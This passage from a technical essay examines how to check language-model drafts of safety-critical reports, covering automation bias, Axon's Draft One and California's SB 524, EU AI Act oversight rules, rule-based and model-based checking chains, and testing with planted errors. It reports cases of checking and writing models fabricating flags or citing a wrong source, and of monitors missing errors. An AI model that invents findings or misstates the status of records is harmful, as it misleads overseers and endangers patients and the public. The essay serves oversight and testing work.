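An operator can read the draft before seeing any flags. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, gives a theoretical argument for this order, based on how safety engineers look for hazards. Siddique describes four ways in which a model's finished analysis can weaken the engineer's own:

- The engineer thinks mainly of the kinds of hazard that the model has listed.
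- Checking the model's findings takes up the time for finding new ones. Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on such checking, but this is not a measurement.
- An engineer who finds a hazard that the model didn't list may doubt it and drop it.
- Managers see the model finish in minutes and allow less time for the whole analysis.

In Siddique's theory, these effects multiply. If each of them leaves the engineer with 80% of the ability to find hazards, all four together leave 0.8⁴, or 41%. How many of them apply depends on the order of the work:

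| Order of work | Effects that remain |
|---|---|
| The model writes the analysis and the engineer reviews it | All four |
| Both work separately and a lead analyst merges the results | Less time |
| The engineer does the analysis and the model only formats it and checks references | None, as long as the model stays out of the analysis itself |
| The engineer does the analysis and the model then looks for gaps | Doubt about own findings, less time |

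The invented figures from the calculation on flags show how much the order could matter. In the last column, the operator first finds 40% of the errors alone and then corrects 90% of the remaining errors that the check flags:

| Sensitivity of the check | No flags | Flags from the start | Own reading first, then flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 34% | 51% |
| 40% | 40% | 48% | 62% |
| 70% | 40% | 69% | 78% |

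Reading the report before seeing the flags gives better results in every row of the table, and it makes the weakest check modestly helpful instead of harmful. But the table assumes that the operator and the check miss errors independently, which is probably too optimistic. It also assumes that the operator reads as carefully as they would without flags to follow, and an operator in a hurry may not. The second look also takes extra time. None of the experiments described here compared the two orders for machine-written reports.

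A short note written before reading the model's draft may be enough, whereas writing a full report first would remove most of the reason for using a model. Before opening the pump-trip draft, the engineer could take two minutes to write down which pump stopped, when, why and whether it is safe to restart. The note would include pump B and probably the valve, and any difference from the draft would stand out. Similarly, a clinician could write down the diagnosis and the prescription before reading the scribe's note.

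### Showing one version or two

If the software has generated a second version of the report, it can show the operator both texts in full or one text with the differences marked. Showing both doubles the reading, and the operator may simply choose the one that sounds better. It may also falsely reassure the operator. For example, both versions of the pump-trip report have the same wrong times, and a reader could easily take the second as confirmation of the first.

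Showing the operator one version of the report with the differences marked requires less reading than showing both versions in full, and each mark can link to the relevant part of the log. The software shouldn't mark the matching claims as confirmed. Like any flag, the marks draw attention away from errors that both versions share. There seems to be no published trial of either display with safety reports, so an organisation that wants to use one should test it on its own staff.

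### Police reports: Draft One and California's SB 524

American police forces already rely on human review of machine-written reports. In 2024, Axon, a maker of Tasers and body cameras, introduced Draft One, which uses a language model to draft incident reports from the audio recorded by an officer's camera. An error in such a report can contribute to a wrongful arrest or conviction, and the report may be an officer's main reminder of what happened when testifying months later.

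Draft One puts bracketed placeholders where the officer should add information, and the officer has to fill them in or delete them. The officer also has to confirm that they have reviewed the text before using it. Police forces can limit the product to minor incidents and can have it insert obvious errors to see whether officers remove them. A placeholder forces the officer to stop at that point in the text, but it appears where the model lacks information, so it doesn't mark confidently stated inventions or misheard sentences.

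The officer has an advantage over most reviewers because they were at the scene. A camera's microphone doesn't record gestures or smells, so the officer has to add these from memory. Reading the draft first could also change that memory. If the draft says that a suspect refused to leave, the officer may come to remember a refusal when the suspect had only asked a question. The short note written before opening the draft would help here too.

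The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, criticised Axon's Draft One in July 2025 because it did not keep the original draft. Without it, a defence lawyer can't tell which sentences came from the model and which from the officer, and nobody can check how much the officer corrected. The group quoted an Axon product manager who had said at an earlier roundtable that the company deliberately designed the product this way, because stored drafts would create more disclosure work for police forces and prosecutors. Axon stresses that officers have to edit and approve each report and remain responsible for it.

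Axon's argument has some merit, since police forces don't normally keep an officer's own unfinished drafts either. But an officer who writes alone is the author of every version. When a machine writes the first draft, the difference between it and the final text is the best available record of whether the officer reviewed it. Deleting the first draft also deprives the police force of the data it needs to find out which errors its officers miss.

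California settled the question in favour of keeping the drafts. Its law SB 524, in force since January 2026, has four main requirements for police reports written wholly or partly with AI:

- The report has to say that AI helped to write it and name the program.
- The officer has to sign a statement that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.
- The police force has to keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report.
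- It also has to keep an audit trail that identifies who used the program and which video or sound recordings it processed.

The signature shows who is responsible, but it can't show that the officer found the errors. The doctors in Biro's study would presumably have signed the drafts they sent. The stored drafts are more useful for checking this, because an auditor can compare a sample of them with the recordings and count how many errors remained in the final reports.

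### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
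- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Another article of the Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For a report-writing model, the operator would at least need access to the source record and the ability to reject a draft. But awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since faulty advice still lowered the scores of the doctors in the Pakistani trial, who had learned to evaluate a model's output critically. The Act sets no minimum number of errors that an overseer has to catch, so a company could meet the wording by providing a training course and a stop button.

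Whether a model that writes safety reports is a high-risk system depends on its purpose, and the Act exempts some systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in law enforcement or critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

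## Combining the checks and testing them with planted errors

A single pipeline can put a report through rules, a comparison of two generations, a proofreading model and an operator's review. It makes sense to run the cheap checks first, so that the operator doesn't spend time on errors that software could have found. After each step, a claim can pass, return to the writing model or go to a person:

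| Step | Passes | Returns for rewriting | Goes to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Numbers, units, times and identifiers that match the source record | Mismatches that the record settles | Claims without an entry in the record, and mismatches that remain after two rewrites |
| Paired generations | Claims on which both versions agree | Differences that the record settles | Differences that the record leaves open |
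| Proofreading | Claims without a flag | Flags that cite a contradicting entry in the record | Flags without such an entry, and all flags of high severity |
| Operator review | Claims that the operator has checked | Drafts with too many errors to correct by hand | Open questions, for example to the engineer who was on shift |

Passing a check only moves a claim on to the next step, and the operator should still check the most important claims even if they have no flag. The table combines features of several published designs, but there seems to be no published test of the whole chain on safety-critical reports.

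### What rules can check

A rule is a short program that compares part of a report with the source record and returns the same verdict every time. It needs the content in a fixed form, so the writing prompt should ask for a table along with the text. For each event, the table gives the equipment, the time, the time zone and the line of the log. With such a table, rules could find four of the five errors in the pump-trip report:

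- One rule converts the trip's 01:42 UTC to 02:42 local time and finds that the draft has 01:42.
- Another compares the pump in the summary with the pump in the log's trip entry.
- A third lists all alarms in the hour before the trip and finds that the valve alarm is missing.
- A fourth looks for a log entry behind each event. The phone call has none, so the question goes to the shift engineer.

The false bearing temperature passes, because the log contains it.

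Language models can be bad at such comparisons. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) describes a test in which researchers put deliberate errors into a table of facts from published studies and asked a language model to check the table against the studies. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed that the researchers had swapped columns and rows, and it cited page numbers in support of the misplaced entries. Newer models may do better, but a rule-based check with access to the correct dates would find all ten wrong ones.

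A rule can check only what it was programmed to check. *FinVerBench* (2026), a test of error detection in financial statements, includes a program with 15 checks on sums and on links between statements, plus comparisons from year to year. The program finds every violation of the relationships it covers, but it can't distinguish a planted error from the ordinary irregularities in real accounts.

Checking that a number appears in the source is not enough either. *FinVeriQA* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about companies. Its code rejects any draft with a number that is missing from a set of computed notes, and can fall back on an answer built directly from the notes, but it doesn't check whether a note belongs to the right company or whether a cited passage supports its sentence. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*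 (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in its own system, which checks that names, numbers and keywords survive an edit. If an edit changes "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent", the text still passes.

If the table accompanying a report lists pump B but the text names pump A, rules that check only the table will miss the mismatch. Software can prevent this by inserting the table's values into the text, so that the model writes only the surrounding sentences.

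Rules can also check the input before the model writes anything. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains (extended preprint)* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that drafts damage reports on medical devices. It requires either full technical details, including the serial number, or a description of the damage with the device category and the party involved. Without one of these, the software does not generate the text, because the model might invent the missing details. Less serious problems can trigger just a warning.

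After the model writes the text, HAIMEDA compares dates, numbers and identifiers using rules, and free text by similarity of meaning. It detected over 83% of the invented structured details and 72% of the invented statements. A rule that compares two dates should never fail, so the misses among the structured details may come from errors in the step that finds dates and numbers in the text.

### Rewriting or asking a person

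Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, tested rules and a checking model together. Six language models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, worked on simulated radiology tasks, such as recording who had been told about a finding. In two of the three configurations, 11 rules could block an entry before the software saved it. In one of these, Gemma-4-31B also reviewed every entry that had passed the rules. The researchers counted the runs in which at least one severe error reached the record:

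| Safeguards | Runs with a severe error |
|---|---|
| Access permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, rules and checking model | 13.2% |

The checking model lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 6.3). The rules lowered it by 2.8 points, but this could be due to chance, because the interval runs from a reduction of 6.1 points to an increase of 0.5.

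In one run, a CT scan had revealed a blood clot in a patient's lung, but there was no record that anyone had passed this on. A chest X-ray from the day before had shown a different problem, which the radiologist had reported by telephone. The model added the X-ray finding to the CT overview as "communicated", which could have made readers think that somebody already knew about the CT results. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. The model then removed the statement and asked for someone to communicate the clot in person.

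Between 64% and 68% of the blocked entries would have caused no violation, so sending every block to a radiologist would have caused mostly unnecessary interruptions. Instead, the software told the model why each entry was blocked and allowed two revisions, and the share of successfully completed tasks did not fall detectably. Returning flagged entries to the model for rewriting is therefore a good default when the record has the information needed to resolve the problem.

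Automatic rewriting can let an uncorrected error through, because each new check is another chance to miss it. Suppose a proofreading model finds a particular error 70% of the time, and the writing model keeps returning the claim unchanged. If the checks are independent, the proofreading model has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of missing the error at least once in three checks. The software should therefore keep every flag until the claim has changed or a person has dismissed it, and limit the number of attempts.

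A rewrite should also change only the flagged claim. If the model rewrites the whole report, it may correct one error and add another. Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues allow only replacements of words and sentences, and their code accepts an edit only after checking it. The rules should run again after every change, including the operator's.

A language model checking a report can flag passages that aren't in it. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, had a language model search documents for planted errors. It found about half of them in single documents but only 2.8% in large batches. In the large batches, it also reported planted phrases that weren't in the documents, such as "telepathic squirrel". If each flag has to quote the passage it refers to, software can search for the quotation and discard the flag if it finds no match.

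*Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026), a design for clinical-trial reports, allows the language model only to propose items for review. A rule or a person then decides whether a claim is wrong. This prevents a proofreading model from replacing a correct claim with a wrong one.

### Three published designs

Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, presented a design at PSAM 18, a conference on safety assessment. Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to fail at a task, such as recognising a leak in a nuclear plant's steam generator. Hildebrandt divides the analysis into small steps and gives each one a contract, which specifies

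- the information the model needs before it can start
- the sources it may use
- the table or other output it must produce
- the status of each claim, such as "unsupported" or "analyst judgement required"
- rules it must never break
- conditions under which it must stop
- the review that a person must complete before the result counts.

For example, a general manual can define what counts as time pressure, but it can't prove how many operators work a particular shift. If the plant's procedure is missing, the model has to stop and ask for it. This could keep the model from inventing details that a later check would have to find. But the software can only confirm that a claim has an entry in its evidence field, not that the evidence is good enough. Hildebrandt warns that a completed form can create false confidence.

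*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes a pipeline at the French company CLEARSY for validating data that control trains. The data include the positions of balises, transponders on the track that send information to passing trains. One rule requires two balises of the same group on the same track section to be at least five metres apart. A solver, a program that tests logical statements, checks the rule for every such pair and returns a counterexample if two balises are too close together.

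Claude drafted the rules, and engineers review them. This review is essential because some drafts were wrong. If the same model writes a report and the rules for checking it, one misunderstanding can affect both. For example, the model might treat UTC as local time in both the rule and the pump-trip report.

The solver has three verdicts: the data satisfy the rule, they violate it, or they contain nothing the rule applies to. In a test on data with planted violations, 28 of 42 rules passed, seven failed and seven did not apply. All seven failures matched planted violations. Counting "does not apply" as a pass would have produced 35 passes and made the check look more thorough than it was.

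The rules cover only part of the task. Lecomte and Germain extracted 147 rules from the railway specifications, but their data allow them to check only 43, and they had written checks for 22 of those. Checking the other 104 requires, for example, a simulation of the equipment on the train. Their main example of the pipeline stopping a mistake is also weak evidence, because the mistake was a technical omission rather than dangerous track data. Claude wrote a scenario file that looked correct, but the simulator did not load it because it lacked two checksums.

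Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, generate reports on cyberattacks and score them against evidence. Other software first analyses the attack and lists its likely stage, the main events, their times and the reason for the response. Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, writes a report from this list. The software then calculates

faithfulness = number of claims supported by the evidence / number of claims

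and has the model write the report again if the score is below 0.8. In simulated attacks, the full system reached an average of 0.92, compared with 0.86 without this final check and 0.68 for the same model with a simpler prompt. An analysis of 200 reports put the rate of invented events at 6.1%, against 21.4% with the simpler prompt. The rate of time errors was still 11.2%.

An average score is a poor basis for accepting a safety-critical report because it gives every claim the same weight. In Phan and colleagues' example, the software accepts a report with a score of 0.83, in which about one claim in six has no support. A pump-trip report with ten claims would score 0.9 even if the unsupported one named the wrong pump to restart. A stricter rule would send every unsupported high-severity claim to a person, whatever the average. The score also does not reflect errors in the evidence list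 or omissions. In addition, the researchers measured success with the same score that triggers a rewrite.

| Design | Tested | Only proposed or still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Hildebrandt | Nothing, as the example is illustrative | The step contracts and reviews |
| Lecomte and Germain | 42 rules on data with planted violations, and three on one simulator database | A run of all 82 rules on three databases, counts from the human review, use by signalling engineers |
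| Phan and colleagues | Report scores in simulated attacks | Two-way work between analysts and the system |

None of these designs has yet been shown to reduce the errors that remain after an operator's review.

### The 1,000-claim example through the whole chain

The example from the comparison of generations, in which all rates are assumed, can illustrate what a chain of checks might achieve. A draft has 1,000 claims, 25 of them wrong. Comparing it with a second version flags 14.1 of these errors and misses 10.9. The operator corrects 90% of the flagged errors, so 1.4 of the flagged errors remain.

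The other 10.9 errors remain only if both the proofreading model and the operator miss them. This assumes that the operator corrects everything the proofreading model rightly flags. If the model misses 60% of them and the operator 50%, the number left is

10.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 3.3

and the finished report contains about 4.7 errors. But ten of the 10.9 are errors that the writing model makes in every generation, and they may be hard for other checks too. If the proofreading model misses 90% and the operator 80%, the number left is

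10.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 7.8

and about 9.3 errors remain in all. The chain then removes 63% of the errors instead of 81%. Its designers couldn't tell which case applies from how each check performs on errors in general, since the difference lies in the errors that the comparison has missed.

The same example shows when a rule adds more than another language model. Suppose four of the ten repeated errors are wrong times, and a rule that converts time zones finds all four but nothing else. The alternative is a second proofreading model that misses as large a share of the remaining errors as the first:

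| Added to the chain | Errors left if the model and operator miss 60% and 50% | Errors left if they miss 90% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Rule for times | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Second proofreading model | 3.4 | 8.5 |

If language models find the hidden errors fairly easily, a second model does as well as the rule. If the errors are hard for them, the rule removes 2.9 errors and the second model removes 0.8. Errors that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, which limits the second model. This affects the rule less because the rule doesn't depend on what a model has learned or on how plausible the text sounds. The rule fails for other reasons, such as a wrong time zone in its settings or an error type that nobody has programmed.

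There is little direct evidence for this advantage. Eminovic and colleagues found that adding a language model improved on rules alone, but they did not compare this combination with two language models. In their tests, the models writing the reports opened the misleading document in 83% of the runs that contained one, counting runs with and without errors. When the models made errors, 58% of the wrong statements cited that document. A rule that only requires a citation to an existing document would have passed many of these statements.

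### Planting errors

To find out which case applies, an organisation has to run its checks on reports whose errors it knows. The test set should cover every type of error that could cause harm, with more than one level of severity. For the pump-trip report, it could include these:

| Type | Change to a correct report | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The restart advice names pump A instead of pump B | High |
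| Time | A phone call moves from 02:50 to 02:55 | Low |
| Direction | The bearing temperature "fell" instead of "rose" | High |
| Overstatement | The valve "caused" the low flow instead of "may have caused" it | Medium |
| Omission | The valve alarm is missing | High |
| Invention | A technician has inspected the pump | High |
| Source record | The log has a false but plausible temperature | High |

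Several of these types resemble the errors used in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which tests reviews of scientific manuscripts. The researchers changed numbers, reversed trends and strengthened claims beyond what the results supported. The false source record is a test for the operator.

The answer key also needs testing. Eminovic and colleagues wrote two scripted solutions for every case, one correct and one with the typical error. Their scoring program had to pass the first and detect the second at the right level of severity. This test takes little effort and can find mistakes in the key before they affect the results.

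The test set also needs correct reports, to measure false alarms. The original sample in *FinVerBench* had 43 clean financial statements and 65 with errors. The organisation then has to recalculate the positive predictive value using the error rate of its real reports.

Planted errors may be easier to find than those a model makes itself. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of tests for invented content, distinguishes natural errors, which models make in normal use, from synthetic ones, which researchers create. In a middle group, researchers provoke genuine errors, for example by withholding a text that the model needs. This method suits safety reports well, because a tester can remove a few lines from the log and see whether the writing model leaves a gap or invents something to fill it. Hildebrandt recommends similar test cases, in which the right answer is that a source is missing.

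Detectors can perform far better on planted errors than on errors made by language models. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) examines detectors that compare the meaning of an answer with its source, much as HAIMEDA does for free text. When the errors were created by swapping answers between questions, a detector could separate them from correct answers with no false alarms. On a dataset of language models' own errors, it also flagged every correct answer. Swapped answers are usually off topic, whereas a model's own errors stay on topic and change a detail.

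Synthetic errors can still be useful. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on invented statements added to peer reviews. One detector then found all 20 genuine errors in 1,161 real reviews, but its false-positive rate was 22.1%, so it would wrongly flag about 250 sound reviews. A good test therefore includes planted errors, errors that the writing model made unprompted, and correct reports, with separate results for each. *OptArgus* (2026) follows this plan for errors in mathematical models written by AI. Its experts labelled the unprompted errors only by broad type, because one mistake often led to several others and the finer categories were hard to separate.

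*To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI system that researchers built to find mistakes in scientific papers. The system flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers, and people confirmed 263 of them, a positive predictive value of 83%. That figure doesn't measure how many mistakes the system missed, so the researchers also planted 90 mistakes, and the system found 60% of them.

### Scoring the test

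Flags are usually matched to planted errors by software, and the results need an audit because a program like Song's can count a flag as a match just for having the right line number. Two people could read a random sample of matches and apparent misses without knowing which check produced them. They should also read some flags that match no planted error, since these may be correct too.

To measure how often checks miss the same errors, the tester runs every check on the same set of errors and records the results in one table, with a row for each error and a column for each check. Running the second check only on errors the first missed would give the same joint miss rate for the pair, but it wouldn't show how well the second check works on its own. The tester should test operators under working conditions, with the flags they would normally see, because flags change how people read. The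 tester should also give them some reports without flags for comparison.

The results should list severe errors separately, since a low overall miss rate can hide them. If the organisation plants errors in live reports, the software must block the release of any report that still contains one.

A test's results also apply only to the models used in it. OpenAI offered no dated version of GPT-6.1-Sol when Eminovic and colleagues ran their study, so the company could change the model behind the name at any time. An organisation that uses such a model should repeat the test regularly, not only when it changes its own prompts or rules.

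### How many errors a test needs

If a chain finds all the errors in a test, its miss rate is not necessarily zero. Let *p* be the true miss rate. The probability of no miss in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%. For 300 trials,

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the miss rate could still be about 1%. A handy approximation is 3 / *n*. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a chain would have to find about 3,000 errors without a miss. A single miss in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

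The upper limit on the miss rate is higher for each type of error than for all types combined. If the 300 errors are split evenly among five types, each type has only 60 trials, and the miss rate could still be as high as 4.9% even with a perfect result. The *HalluPeer* detector's result of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14%.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose a tester plants each of 30 errors in ten similar reports. If the chain always catches all ten copies of an error or misses all ten, the test has 30 independent trials instead of 300, and the limit is 9.5% instead of 1%. Running the same report through the chain ten times has the same problem. The statistical analysis in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* allows for this by grouping all results on the same planted error.

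Even with 3,000 independent trials, the limit holds only for errors like those in the test, so it doesn't cover types of error that nobody thought to plant.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate the number of errors in real reports, where nobody has the full list. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces the method to estimates of migrating fish in 1896 and of waterfowl in 1930. A biologist marks some of the fish in a lake and later catches a second sample. If a tenth of the second sample has marks, the marked fish probably make up about a tenth of the population.

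The mathematician George Pólya suggested applying the idea to two proofreaders, as Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, explains. Let *e* be the unknown number of errors, and let the proofreaders find each error with probabilities *p* and *q*. The first then finds about *a* = *pe* errors and the second about *b* = *qe*. If they work independently, both find about *c* = *pqe* of the same errors. Therefore

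a × b / c = (pe × qe) / (pqe) = e

Song's counts make it possible to test the formula. Opus found 56 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so the estimate is

56 × 64 / 35 ≈ 102

but the texts contained 150. The two models together had found 85, so the formula suggests that they missed 17 errors instead of 65. Because their results are correlated, they had more errors in common than the 24 or so expected from independent reviews (56 × 64 / 150), and the larger overlap makes the total look smaller.

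With two language models, the estimate should therefore be read as a rough minimum. With a rule and a language model, it can instead be too high. If the rule finds only wrong times and the model finds only other errors, the overlap is zero and the estimate is infinite. The formula is therefore least useful for checks that complement each other best. A person must also remove false alarms first, because they would inflate the counts.

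Comparing more checks doesn't reveal the errors that all of them miss. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares nine lists of studies that people and language models had selected for a review. Of 316 studies that proved relevant, seven appeared on only one list, in each case a list made by people. But the researchers could confirm that a study was relevant only if at least one of the original selections had included it, so their data couldn't show how many relevant studies every selection had missed.

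Planted errors provide another way to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose a tester adds 100 errors to a batch of real reports, and the chain finds 80 of them along with 20 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reports contained about 20 / 0.8 = 25 real errors, and about five remain. If the chain finds only half of the real errors, the reports contained 40, and 20 remain. The organisation can narrow this range by having people check a random sample of the reports in full against their source records.
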